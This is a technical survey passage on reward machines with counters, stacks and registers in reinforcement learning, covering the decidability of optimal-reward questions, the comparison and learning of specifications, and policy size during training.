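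The answer applies only to the chosen H. In the example with the two loops, the reward is unreachable with H = 100 and reachable with H = 200. Anyone who shortens the episodes to speed up training should therefore repeat the check.

The specifier can also limit the pattern of the run instead of its length. *A Perfect Model for Bounded Verification* (2012) considers patterns made of fixed blocks of transitions, each repeated any number of times, such as one loop followed by another. Reachability along a given pattern is NP-complete, even for machines that have a stack and several counters with zero tests. A "no" rules out only runs that follow the pattern, but it covers such runs of any length.

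## Computing how much reward the best policy can earn

A reachable reward may still be rare, so a specifier who wants to know how well an agent could do has to ask more. There are four separate questions:

- *Positive probability.* Can some policy earn the reward with a probability above 0? This is reward reachability.
- *Probability one.* Can some policy earn it with probability 1?
- *Threshold.* Can some policy achieve a value above a given number, such as 0.9?
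- *Approximation.* What is the best achievable value, to within a given error, such as 0.01?

For a finite product with known probabilities, linear programming finds the exact optimum, which answers all four questions. The first two answers depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

With unbounded memory, whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 can depend on the exact transition probabilities, even when the possible transitions stay the same. Suppose an office has one unfilled coffee order. At each step, the agent fills an order with probability p, and otherwise a new order arrives. The agent earns a reward of 1 when no orders are left. Let x be the probability of ever clearing one order. Then x = p + (1 − p)x², because after a new arrival the agent has two orders to clear. The correct value of x is the smaller of the two solutions, 1 and p/(1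 − p). The agent therefore succeeds with probability 1 when p = 0.6, but only 2/3 when p = 0.4.

The value can also be irrational. If orders arrive in pairs and p = ½, the equation becomes x = ½ + ½x³, and the value is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

For the probability of success without discounting, the four questions have these answers:

| Memory | Positive probability | Probability one | Above a threshold | Within a given error |
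|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One counter that has to reach 0 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Decidability unknown | Exponential time |
| Stack, calls with one exit | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial memory | Polynomial memory |
| Stack, calls with several exits | Polynomial time | Undecidable | Only semi-decidable | Undecidable |
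| Two counters with zero tests | Only semi-decidable | Undecidable | Only semi-decidable | Undecidable |

The last row follows from a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when a two-counter program halts. The best policy earns 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't, so even estimating this value to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem.

### Bringing one counter to zero

In a one-counter MDP, the agent chooses some moves, chance decides others, and each move changes the counter by at most 1. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek et al., 2009) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether the agent can bring the counter to 0 with probability 1. If it can, a policy that ignores the counter's value is enough. When the counter is large, the policy needs an average change per step of 0 or less, and it must always have some way to lower the counter, which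 rules out repeating a cycle of moves that leaves the counter unchanged.

A reward machine often requires the counter to be 0 in a particular state, for example when the agent is in the office. Deciding whether a policy can achieve this with probability 1 is PSPACE-hard, and Brázdil and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm. The algorithm works because the counter values from which the agent can succeed eventually follow a repeating pattern. For example, an agent that always delivers two coffees at a time can reach 0 only from even numbers. With n control states, the pattern starts repeating by 2ⁿ, so a finite table can describe it.

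With chosen end states, a value of 1 doesn't guarantee that any policy succeeds with probability 1. Suppose an agent can collect as many tokens as it likes and then use them one at a time, each with a 50 per cent chance of earning the reward. With n tokens it succeeds with probability 1 − ½ⁿ. The best value is 1 because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy reaches it, and an agent that collects tokens for ever earns nothing. The exponential-time algorithm detects only policies that reach 1 exactly. When Piribauer and Baier reviewed the problem in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023), it was still unknown whether an algorithm can decide if the best value is 1.

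Capping the counter produces a finite MDP that can be solved, but it can give the wrong value. In the example with p = 0.4, the agent eventually clears the list with probability 2/3. If the office turns away new orders once the list is full, this probability becomes 1 for any cap. If a full list instead counts as failure and p = 0.5, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 1/N for a cap of N, although the true probability is 1.

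*Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) shows how to choose a cap with a guaranteed bound on the error. As the counter grows, the best probability of reaching 0 approaches the best probability of driving the counter down without limit, which can be computed in polynomial time. The algorithm uses this second probability as the value at the cap, and a bound on random fluctuations determines how high the cap must be.

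With p = 0.4, the second probability is 0 and an agent with N orders succeeds with probability (2/3)ᴺ. Treating 12 orders as failure therefore changes the result by less than 0.01. In general, the cap can be exponential in the size of the MDP, so the algorithm takes time exponential in that size, but only polynomial in the number of digits of precision. The theorem covers reaching 0 in any state, so it doesn't directly cover a reward that also requires the agent to be in the office.

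### Thresholds and an open problem in number theory

An approximation usually settles a threshold question too. If the value is 0.87 to within 0.01, it is below 0.9. But an approximation doesn't help when the value is so close to the threshold that no chosen precision separates them. Piribauer and Baier proved that an algorithm that answers the threshold question in every one-counter case would also solve the Positivity problem, a question about linear recurrence sequences that has been open for decades.

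Each term of a linear recurrence sequence of order k is a weighted sum of the previous k terms, with fixed weights. The Fibonacci sequence has order 2 because each term is the sum of the previous two. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given sequence contains a 0, and the Positivity problem is to decide whether all its terms are at least 0.

An algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem. If u is a linear recurrence sequence of integers, then so is the sequence with terms uₙ² − 1. These terms are −1 wherever u is 0 and at least 0 everywhere else, so they are all nonnegative exactly when u has no zeros.

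To connect these sequences with rewards, Piribauer and Baier build an MDP in which the agent faces the same choice between two actions at different counter values. At value n, the sign of uₙ determines which action is better. A policy that always takes the first action is optimal if every term is at least 0, and its value is a computable fraction. If any term is negative, switching to the second action at that counter value earns slightly more. The best value therefore exceeds that fraction exactly when the sequence has a negative term.

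The same hardness applies to other specifications that a designer might write:

- Keep the battery above 0 for ever with probability above 0.9.
- Finish with at least five more coffees than letters with probability above 0.9.
- Clear all orders in an expected time below 100 steps.

The proof depends on the agent having choices. Without them, deciding whether the probability of reaching 0 exceeds a threshold takes only polynomial memory. The proof also needs a total that can both rise and fall. If the total can only rise, as when the machine counts letters but never subtracts coffees, exponential time is enough to compare the probability of exceeding a bound with a threshold. Requirements on several totals at once are undecidable in general when the totals can both rise and fall.

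*On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020), which contains the first version of these results, extends the hardness result to a probability-one question about frequency-LTL, a temporal logic that can express how often a condition holds.

Hardness of this kind means that a general algorithm for the threshold questions would require a breakthrough in number theory, but it doesn't prove that the questions are undecidable. Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* that Skolem is decidable up to order 4 and Positivity up to order 5. They give a sequence of order 6 for which they cannot solve Skolem and one of order 10 for which they cannot solve Positivity. Deciding Positivity for all sequences of order 6 would require substantial new results on how closely fractions can approximate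 certain transcendental numbers.

Some results depend on unproved assumptions. For example, the Skolem problem would be decidable for all sequences if certain heuristics about the gaps between prime numbers were correct. According to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026), proving that "large" zeros don't exist would be enough. In November 2026, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still listed the problem as open, and *Certified p-adic normal forms* (2026) gave order 4 as the limit of what is decidable without further assumptions.

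### Why a stack makes thresholds undecidable

With a stack, the problem is undecidable. Hahn and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether some policy for a recursive MDP (an MDP whose components can call one another) earns more than a given expected reward, even if every policy ends after a finite expected number of steps.

Their proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which move to a random next state for each letter they read. No algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability above ½. The recursive MDP turns the search for this word into a task for the agent:

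1. The agent chooses a word and pushes its letters onto the stack, last letter first.
2. When it has finished, it takes a "start" action.
3. The letters come off the stack in reading order. Each one moves the automaton to a random next state.
4. When the stack is empty, the automaton's final state determines the reward.

The agent has no choices in step 3, so it must commit to the whole word before it sees any of the random moves. Each call returns the automaton's state, so the construction needs several exits.

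To make every policy end, Hahn and colleagues stop the process with a fixed probability at each letter the agent chooses. This leaves a gap in their written proof, which gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, and requires a value of at least ½. If the stopping probability is 0.01, the process gets through a 69-letter word with probability below ½, so an algorithm would only have to test shorter words.

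Changing the rewards fixes the proof. Suppose acceptance earns 1, rejection earns −1 and an early stop earns 0. A word of n letters that the automaton accepts with probability P then has the value 0.99ⁿ × (2P − 1), which is above 0 exactly when P is above ½. Words of every length now matter, however small their values. If the only word with P above ½ has 1,000 letters and P = 0.6, its value is about 0.000009. Longer words can have values even closer to 0, so no fixed precision is enough to rule them all out.

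The repaired construction also works for a pushdown reward machine in a finite environment. The agent's actions push the letters, and the environment then produces a random event at each step. The machine pops a letter and uses it and the event to choose its next state. Discounting multiplies the value of each word by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so the threshold question remains undecidable for discounted rewards, as Hahn and colleagues state for recursive MDPs.

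Approximation also fails without discounting or a guarantee that runs end. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that no algorithm can approximate the best termination probability of every recursive MDP to within any useful error. Hahn and colleagues make approximation possible by assuming known bounds on the stack's expected height and on the expected reward of every policy, which the specifier has to supply. If the expected height starts at no more than c and falls by at least μ for each step that the process is still running, the expected number of steps is at most c/μ. With c = 1 and μ = 0.1, that is at most ten steps, so the probability of still running after 1,000 steps is at most 0.01. An algorithm can then cut runs off at a suitable point, bound the reward earned after it, and solve the resulting finite MDP.

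### Calls with a single exit

If every component has one exit, a call returns no information, so the agent can optimise the call separately from what follows. The value of a call is then the best value inside the component plus the best value after the return. This gives one equation for each of finitely many positions, regardless of the stack's height, and the agent can use the same policy at every height. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that the threshold question for termination probability in these models is decidable in polynomial memory.

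In the single-exit version of Hahn and colleagues' cloud server, a task's priority cannot be upgraded, and each run of the interruption routine costs 0.01. With probability 0.3, a run is itself interrupted, which adds two more runs, one for the new interruption and one to restart the old one. The expected cost h of a run, including any runs it triggers, therefore satisfies h = 0.01 + 0.3 × 2h, which gives h = 0.025. This equation covers any number of nested interruptions. If the probability of interruption were 0.5 or more, the expected cost would be infinite.

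The other costs follow from h:

- *Reliable server.* A subtask costs 1.5. With probability 0.3, an interruption adds h but earns 0.2 in compensation. The expected cost is 1.5 + 0.3 × (0.025 − 0.2) = 1.4475.
- *Fast server.* A subtask costs 1 but crashes with probability 0.4. Even if the agent switches to the reliable server after a crash, the expected cost is 1 + 0.4 × 1.4475 = 1.579.
- *Whole task.* Running it in one piece costs 8. Splitting it into three subtasks and combining the results costs 1 in total, plus 3 × 1.4475, which makes 5.3425.

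The best policy splits the task and uses the reliable server. Hahn and colleagues report the same optimum for the full model, where the best policy never upgrades.

### Why discounting makes approximation possible

Discounting limits how much the distant future can matter, whatever kind of memory the machine has. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first k steps are worth at most γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …, which equals γᵏ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01, we need 10 × 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.01, which holds once k is at least 66.

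An algorithm can therefore list every configuration the product can reach within 66 steps, give those reached at step 66 the value 0, and work backwards with value iteration. The computed value is at most 0.01 below the true optimum, and the policy it finds also earns within 0.01 of that optimum.

This works for counters with zero tests, stacks and registers with arithmetic, provided that:

- the environment is finite and its transition probabilities are known;
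- the machine's next configuration and reward are computable at every step, so no sequence of silent moves runs for ever;
- the rewards have a known bound.

The last condition matters for machines that output the contents of a register. If the reward doubles at every step, the total grows without limit even with a discount of 0.9.

The number of steps needed for the same error rises quickly as γ approaches 1, to 917 for γ = 0.99 and 11,508 for γ = 0.999. The amount of computation per step depends on the memory. With 100 control states and two counters that change by at most 1, the product can reach at most 100 × 67² = 448,900 configurations within 66 steps. A stack that records one of four directions per step could have 4⁶⁶ different contents after 66 steps, far too many to list.

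Discounting also provides the bounds required for Hahn and colleagues' approximation theorem. But their general formula gives a cut-off of 110,000 steps for γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, so the direct calculation is much better when rewards are discounted.

The transition probabilities may be estimates. Hahn and colleagues show that if the errors in these probabilities add up to ε, the discounted value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ)² for rewards between 0 and 1, regardless of the stack's height. With γ = 0.9, a total error of 0.0001 changes the value by at most 0.01.

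### Exact thresholds and undiscounted success

Approximating the discounted value can show whether it is strictly above or below a threshold. The algorithm computes a lower bound from the first k steps, adds γᵏ/(1 − γ) to get an upper bound, and increases k until both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. If the value equals the threshold, the algorithm may never stop. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this kind of argument for environments with uncertain probabilities or hidden states, and shows that deciding whether the value is above a threshold c is semi-decidable in these environments.

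For two counters with zero tests, no better general method exists. The reward machine that simulates a program has a discounted value above 0 if and only if the program halts. With γ = 0.9 and a program that halts after 1,000 steps, the value is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The 66-step calculation gives 0, which is correct to within 0.01 but doesn't show whether the reward is reachable.

Maximizing discounted value is also different from maximizing the probability of success. Suppose an agent can either take a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails, or follow a safe route that always earns the reward on the eighth step. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.5 and the safe route 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so the best discounted policy fails half the time even though another policy always succeeds. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the safe route the better choice, because it is then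 worth about 0.93. But if the time to success has no known limit, the person specifying the reward can't tell in advance how high γ must be.

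## Comparing, combining and inferring specifications

A maintainer may want to check whether a simplified machine still gives the same rewards, add a requirement to an existing specification, or reconstruct a specification from recorded runs. Algorithms exist for all three tasks when the machines are finite. With unbounded memory, some of these tasks no longer have an algorithm, even when reward reachability is still decidable.

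### Same successes and same rewards

Two machines are equivalent if they accept the same event sequences. If an old machine accepts every sequence that a new one accepts (inclusion), the new one is at least as strict. Most of the theory is about acceptance, but a reward machine outputs a number at every step.

Xu and colleagues turn a finite reward automaton with n states into a DFA with n + 1 states that reads pairs of an event and a reward, such as (office, 1). If the reward automaton would give that reward for that event, the DFA makes the same move as the automaton. Otherwise, it enters a rejecting state and stays there. Two reward automata give the same rewards exactly when their DFAs accept the same sequences of pairs.

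The construction doesn't change the memory, so it also works for machines with counters, a stack or registers, as long as they have finitely many rewards. Any algorithm that compares accepted sequences can therefore compare rewards step by step. The construction can't show whether one machine is stricter than another. Each event sequence has only one correct reward sequence, so inclusion between the pairs means equivalence. To test strictness, the maintainer has to compare the sequences that earn the success reward.

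Two machines can also differ only on sequences that never occur. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several machines can therefore encode the same reward function. For example, one version of the letter task (N As, one B, then N Cs) may ignore a C at the start while another treats it as a failure, but this makes no difference if the agent cannot reach a C before an A. To exclude impossible runs, the maintainer can have both machines read the environment's transitions (s, a, s′) instead of events and compare the two products.

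### One counter

Suppose a maintainer has two versions of the letter task that both give a reward at the last C. Version 1 has an extra initial state for the first A, so its counter holds N − 1 when B arrives. Version 2 has no extra state, so it counts all N As and subtracts 1 at B. After five As, the counters hold 4 and 5, but after B, both hold 4, and the versions give the same rewards from then on. If the maintainer forgets the subtraction, the sequence A, B, C reveals the mistake, because only version 1 gives a reward at that C.

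Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013), in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete*, proved that if two deterministic one-counter machines differ, they differ on some sequence whose length is at most polynomial in their number of states. The best earlier bound, from 1975, was superpolynomial. If L is the polynomial bound, a search for such a sequence has to cover at most n × m × (L + 1)² pairs of configurations for machines with n and m states. The theorem concerns which sequences the machines accept, and the construction with pairs extends it to rewards.

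The two machines together have two counters, which could make the search for a distinguishing sequence undecidable. The proof depends on the fact that the counters cannot move independently for long without revealing a difference between the machines. In a shortest distinguishing sequence, a long climb in the counter values would have to keep them in a linear relation, such as one always exceeding the other by one. Böhm and colleagues show that a shortest sequence cannot contain such a climb.

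Strictness does not relate the counters in this way, and inclusion is undecidable. *On History-Deterministic One-Counter Nets* (2022) credits this result to Leslie Valiant's thesis. A proof can start from any program with two counters, x and y. Each event records one instruction and the result of any zero test it makes.

- The new machine tracks x. It accepts a sequence if the instructions are in a correct order, all the results for x are right, and the program halts.
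- The old machine tracks y. It accepts a sequence if at least one result for y is wrong.

The new machine is at least as strict as the old one exactly when every sequence the new machine accepts contains a mistake about y. That means no correct run halts, so an algorithm that decides inclusion would solve the halting problem.

A maintainer can still compare a counter machine with a finite one. For example, checking whether the new machine ever rewards a run in which a decoration breaks requires only one counter, because a finite machine can track the decorations. The maintainer can then answer the question by checking reward reachability.

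### Equal totals

Sometimes a maintainer deliberately moves a reward to a different step. For example, the old machine might give a reward of 1 for the first coffee and 1 at the end, while the new one gives 2 at the end. The rewards differ at two steps, but the undiscounted total is the same for every completed run.

Mathew, Penelle and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence of Deterministic Weighted Real-time One-Counter Automata*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that can check whether two machines always produce the same total reward. Their machines read an event at every step, change the counter by at most 1 each time, and multiply the weights along a run. If each reward r is encoded as a weight of 2ʳ, multiplying the weights adds the rewards. Giving unfinished runs a weight of 0 limits the comparison to completed runs.

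Computing a discounted total requires addition as well as multiplication. *Weighted one-deterministic-counter automata* (Mathew, Penelle and colleagues, 2023) allows several weighted paths for the same event sequence, as long as they all change the counter in the same way. The machine multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results. To compute a discounted total, it can use one path for each reward, multiplying by γ for every step before the reward, then by the reward itself, and then by 1 for each remaining step. Equivalence remains decidable in polynomial time, and if two machines differ, the algorithm returns a sequence on which they do. It would distinguish the two coffee machines, because moving a reward to a later step lowers its discounted value.

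The same paper gives a polynomial-time test for whether a finite weighted machine can compute the same function. A maintainer can use it to check whether an existing specification needs its counter.

*On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) shows how to check, in randomised polynomial time, whether two finite machines with random transitions and integer costs have the same probability distribution of total cost.

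### The other kinds of memory

The following results cover accepted sequences. All machines are deterministic.

| Memory | Equivalence | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| One counter with zero tests | NL-complete | Undecidable |
| One stack | Decidable, but the known upper bound is a tower of exponentials | Undecidable |
| Two counters with zero tests | Undecidable | Undecidable |
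| Counters with a fixed limit on changes of direction | Decidable | Decidable |
| Counters without zero tests | Ackermann-complete | Decidable, with an Ackermannian upper bound |
| Clocks | Decidable | Decidable |
| Registers with equality tests only | Decidable | Decidable |

*Stacks.* Géraud Sénizergues solved a famous open problem by proving that equivalence is decidable for deterministic stack machines. According to *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018), the problem's exact complexity is still far from clear, because the best lower bound is only P-hardness. Equivalence is easier to decide for machines that switch between pushing and popping a limited number of times. Böhm and colleagues cite a coNP upper bound for these machines, which include the maze machine. Inclusion is undecidable even for stack machines with only one state, as *A Note on Limited Pushdown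 Alphabets in Stateless Deterministic Pushdown Automata* (2012) notes.

A reward machine with two counters can simulate any program and give a reward only if the program halts. If the program runs forever, and only then, this machine is equivalent to one that never gives a reward. Deciding equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem.

Running two counter machines side by side, when their counters can change direction only a limited number of times, gives a machine of the same kind. To test inclusion, an algorithm can check whether the combined machine can reach a point where the new specification accepts and the old one rejects. The letter and mail tasks both meet the limit, so the negative result for one-counter machines does not apply to their specifications.

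*Language Inclusion for Boundedly-Ambiguous Vector Addition Systems is Decidable* (2022) shows that language inclusion is decidable for these systems, which can have any number of counters but no zero tests. The worst-case complexity is enormous. Allowing zero tests makes inclusion undecidable even with a single counter.

*Determinisability of register and timed automata* (Clemente, Lasota and Piórkowski, 2021) explains that inclusion is decidable for deterministic timed and register machines because swapping acceptance and rejection gives another machine of the same kind. This does not hold in general for nondeterministic machines. Roy and colleagues require their timed reward machines to be deterministic, so a maintainer can check that "deliver within eight time units" is stricter than "deliver within ten" by searching the clock regions of both machines together. For one standard kind of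 deterministic register machine, *Bisimilarity in fresh-register automata* (2020) proves that deciding whether two machines differ is NP-complete. Registers with addition can imitate two counters, which makes both inclusion and equivalence undecidable.

A state in a timed machine can give a reward for each unit of waiting time, so a comparison of two machines should combine the waiting and transition rewards. Suppose a guard forces the agent to wait exactly three units and γ = 0.9. A waiting reward of −1 per unit plus 5 for the transition gives 2.29 at that decision, and so does −2 per unit plus 7.71. A check that compares the waiting and transition rewards separately would report a difference even though the agent receives the same amount.

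### Combining two specifications

Adding a finite-state requirement to a counter or stack machine may take more states, but it doesn't take another counter or stack. For example, "complete the letter task and never break a decoration" needs the original counter and a few more states. Combining two tasks that both need unbounded memory can require a more powerful machine.

Suppose every run consists of As, then Bs, then Cs. One specification requires as many Bs as As, and another requires as many Cs as Bs. A machine with one stack can check either specification alone. Together they require equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs, and by the pumping lemma, no machine with one stack can check this. Deterministic stack machines are therefore not closed under "and". They are closed under "not", and "φ and ψ" means the same as "not (not φ or not ψ)", so they cannot be closed under "or".

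Two one-counter machines running side by side can check both conditions. Reward reachability stays decidable in this example because each counter rises once and falls once, but it may become undecidable if the counters can change direction any number of times. For example, in the program with counters x and y, one machine can check the results for x and another can check those for y. Reachability is decidable for each machine alone, but a sequence that satisfies both is a correct halting run, so reachability for the combination is undecidable in general.

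An agent can still train on the combined reward, because both machines can process each event as it arrives. However, an algorithm is no longer guaranteed to be able to determine whether any run earns that reward.

Clocks and equality registers combine without this problem. Two deterministic machines with j and k clocks or registers combine into one with j + k, although each extra clock means that searching the regions takes more computation.

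### When events determine the height of the stack

Two stacks are hard to combine because one may grow while the other shrinks. Alur and Madhusudan (2005), in *Visibly Pushdown Languages*, prevent this by dividing the events into three groups. Every event in the first group pushes a symbol chosen by the machine, every event in the second removes a symbol, and the rest leave the stack unchanged.

Two visibly pushdown machines with the same division always have stacks of the same height, so a single stack can hold pairs of symbols, one for each machine. Suppose an agent in the maze must return by the same route and close every door it opened on the way out. The first machine stores directions, and the second stores "opened" or "not opened". When the agent opens a door and goes up through it, the combined machine pushes (up, opened). On the agent's way back, the machine removes the pair and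 checks both requirements at once.

Visibly pushdown machines allow the comparisons that ordinary stack machines do not. Alur and Madhusudan prove that the class is closed under "and", "or" and "not". Checking inclusion is EXPTIME-complete for nondeterministic machines. *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata*, a survey that uses another name for the same machines, reports that it takes polynomial time for deterministic ones, which include all those in a reward specification.

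Some of the earlier tasks fit this design, and others do not:

| Task | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| N As, one B, then N Cs | Yes. A pushes and C pops, but a C before B has to count as a failure because the machine can't ignore it. |
| Equal letters and coffees, with coffees never ahead | Yes. A letter pushes and a coffee pops. |
| Equal letters and coffees in any order | No. A coffee should pop when coffees are behind and push when they are ahead. |
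| As many Bs as As, and as many Cs as Bs | No. B should pop for the first condition and push for the second. |
| Maze with the labels "up", "down", "left" and "right" | No. "Up" pushes on the way out and pops on the way back. |
| Maze with separate labels for outward and return moves | Yes. Outward moves push and return moves pop. |

CaRet formulas also need the separate maze labels. A labelling function can supply them if it stores one bit recording whether the agent has found the treasure.

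### Learning a finite reward machine

Sometimes the maintainer has only the environment's rewards and no written machine. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm learns a DFA from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the task accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

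L\* keeps a table of histories and continuations. If only the first coffee delivery earns a reward of 1, part of a table for rewards could look like this. Each entry is the reward for the last event:

| History | Then office | Then coffee, office |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 |
| coffee, office | 0 | 0 |

With only the first column, the histories "nothing" and "coffee, office" have the same row, so the learner proposes a machine with two states. That machine wrongly rewards a second delivery. The counterexample "coffee, office, coffee, office" leads the learner to add the second column, which separates the two histories and gives a third state. The rows approximate the equivalence classes of the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

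In Xu and colleagues' method, the reinforcement-learning agent acts as the teacher. It answers a membership query by trying to produce the required events in the environment, guided by a separate set of Q-values. For an equivalence query, it trains on the proposed machine and looks for a run whose rewards don't match. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the machine is correct, but the method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if episodes are long enough. In two grid environments, it converged at least 88.8 per cent faster than three other methods, some of which did not converge.

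JIRP, the algorithm of Xu, Gavran and colleagues, infers a reward machine without membership queries. It trains with its current machine, saves every run with unexpected rewards, and uses a satisfiability solver to find the smallest machine that fits all saved runs. In a driving task where the car had to stop at some intersections but not others, JIRP found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps. Two methods that did not infer a machine still received almost no reward after up to two million steps.

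### Learning a counter, a stack or registers

A finite-state learner never finishes the unlimited letter task, because each larger N produces a new counterexample. The machine grows towards 2M + 1 working states, where M is the largest N observed. The learner has to search for a machine with a counter instead.

Earlier algorithms for one-counter machines looked for a repeating pattern in the finite machine as the counter rose, but this pattern can be exponentially long. Suppose an agent collects n letters, presses a button marked with a prime number that must divide n, and then makes n deliveries. With buttons for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, a one-counter machine needs a cycle for each prime, and the cycle lengths total 28. In the finite machine, the pattern repeats only every 2,310 letters, the product of the primes.

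*Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) presents OL\*, an algorithm that learns these machines without waiting for the whole pattern. It first learns a DFA that is correct for all sequences up to a polynomial length. It then looks for chains of DFA states that could correspond to the same machine state at counter values i, i + d, i + 2d and so on. If the smallest correct machine has n states, some suitable chain has d ≤ n². The algorithm tries polynomially many chains, builds a one-counter machine from each and tests it.

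OL\* also doesn't need a teacher who reveals the counter's value. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (2021) relied on the teacher for this information, which an environment that only gives rewards can't provide. However, OL\* requires the shortest counterexample each time, and an exploring agent may find a much longer one first. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith note that a query comparing two machines on all sequences up to a given length could remove this requirement.

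OL\* can learn a machine that is polynomially larger than necessary. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard even when the events determine how the counter changes. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024), in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries*, use a satisfiability solver to find a smallest machine whose counter changes in the same way as the target's. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) instead merges states.

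Visibly pushdown machines are easier to learn if the division of events is known. In the maze, a program can match each return move with its outward move before learning begins. The events become pairs such as "down, after up", and a finite machine only has to check that each pair contains opposite moves. Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025), in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, similarly handle the stack in a preprocessing step before applying RPNI, a standard algorithm that learns finite machines from accepted and rejected sequences. *V-Star* (2024) uses queries instead. Given the division, it needs polynomially many membership queries and at most one equivalence query per state of the smallest machine of its type.

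To learn a register machine, an algorithm also has to discover which values matter later. If "pick up parcel 7, deliver parcel 7" succeeds but "pick up parcel 7, deliver parcel 3" fails, the machine must store the parcel number. The number of tests needed to try every pattern of equal and unequal values grows exponentially with the length of the continuation. The 2026 algorithm of Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues reuses what earlier tests revealed about these dependencies. In one of their examples, it separates two machine states with a single test where its predecessor would use 17. It also needed fewer tests in experiments that included five servers for DTLS, a security protocol.

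All these algorithms for counters, stacks and registers learn which sequences to accept. They can learn rewards if the sequences consist of event–reward pairs, as in the construction for finite reward automata.

No program can decide, for every pair of machines with two counters and zero tests, whether the two are equivalent. A program can still search for a small counting machine that fits recorded runs, because it can test any candidate without silent moves by replaying the runs on it. But if the runs of the letter task only go up to N = 3, a finite machine with seven working states fits them as well as a counting machine does, and the two give different rewards at N = 4.

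## Training an agent when the machine's memory is unbounded

Tabular Q-learning stores an estimate for every action in every product state, so the machine's memory multiplies the size of the table. In the treasure maze, where the agent must return by the same route, the stack holds moves in four directions, which gives 1,398,101 possible stacks with at most 10 entries. An agent that sees only the top symbol can distinguish only five cases, one for each direction and one for the empty stack. Most methods for training with counters and stacks either shrink the table or update many of its entries at once.

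### How large the policy becomes

Varricchione and colleagues prove bounds for episodes of n steps. Let g be the number of distinct stack symbols, m the maximum number of symbols that one transition can add, and e the maximum number of silent moves that add symbols before the machine reads its next event. The stack grows by at most m(e + 1) symbols per step, so its height is at most L = nm(e + 1).

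| What the policy sees | Factor by which the table grows |
|---|---|
| Whole stack, g ≥ 2 | At most about gᴸ |
| Whole stack, g = 1 | At most L + 1 |
| Top k symbols, g ≥ 2 | About gᵏ |
| Top k symbols, g = 1 | k + 1 |
| All counters | At most about gᴸ for a suitable counting machine, but at least about 2ⁿ for some tasks |

Only the top-k bounds don't depend on the episode length. In a 5 by 5 maze, an agent that sees the top symbol needs 250 rows (25 cells × 2 machine states × 5 views), however long the route is.

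The whole-stack bound includes every string of stack symbols, even those that never occur. The stack machine for the letter task (N As, one B, then N Cs) has two symbols, # and □, so the theorem gives an exponential bound. But the stack is always one # with some number of □s on top, so at most n + 1 different stacks occur in n steps.

The lower bound for counters comes from reversed paths, where the machine needs a separate configuration for each of the 2ⁿ routes through n left and right doors. The bound applies to a machine that works for routes of every length. If an episode has only n steps, the agent needs half of them for the way back, so a machine built for that limit needs only about 2ⁿᐟ² configurations, which is still about a million for 40 steps.

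A policy conditioned on the whole stack also grows exponentially on this task, so a stack gives smaller policies than counters only when the agent can't see most of the stack's contents.

### Capping the episode

Q-learning converges only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is impossible with infinitely many counter values. Bester and colleagues therefore limit episodes to H steps, which caps each counter at some value Γ and makes the Q-table finite.

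The cap H also limits which tasks the agent can finish. If the agent has to leave a cell and come back before its letter counts again, the letter task takes at least about 4N steps, so with H = 100 the agent can finish only if N is at most about 25. Discounting can help a designer choose H, because rewards after a certain step add almost nothing to the return.

The number of steps left can affect a product state's value, but the state doesn't include it. An agent one move from the reward can still earn it at step 10, but not after the last step. Adding the number of steps left to the state makes the capped problem Markovian, but multiplies the number of rows by up to H.

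### Showing the agent only the top of the stack

A top-k policy chooses its action based on the environment state, the machine state and the top k stack symbols. The machine still uses the whole stack, so hiding the deeper symbols from the agent doesn't change how rewards are assigned, though it may reduce how much reward the agent can earn.

Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether an agent that sees only the top k symbols of the stack can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. The test runs value iteration on the full product of the environment and the machine, then groups the states that look the same to the agent. If all the states within each group have the same value and the same set of best actions, the best top-k policy is as good as the best policy with the whole stack. The product must be finite, so the designer has to limit the stack's height.

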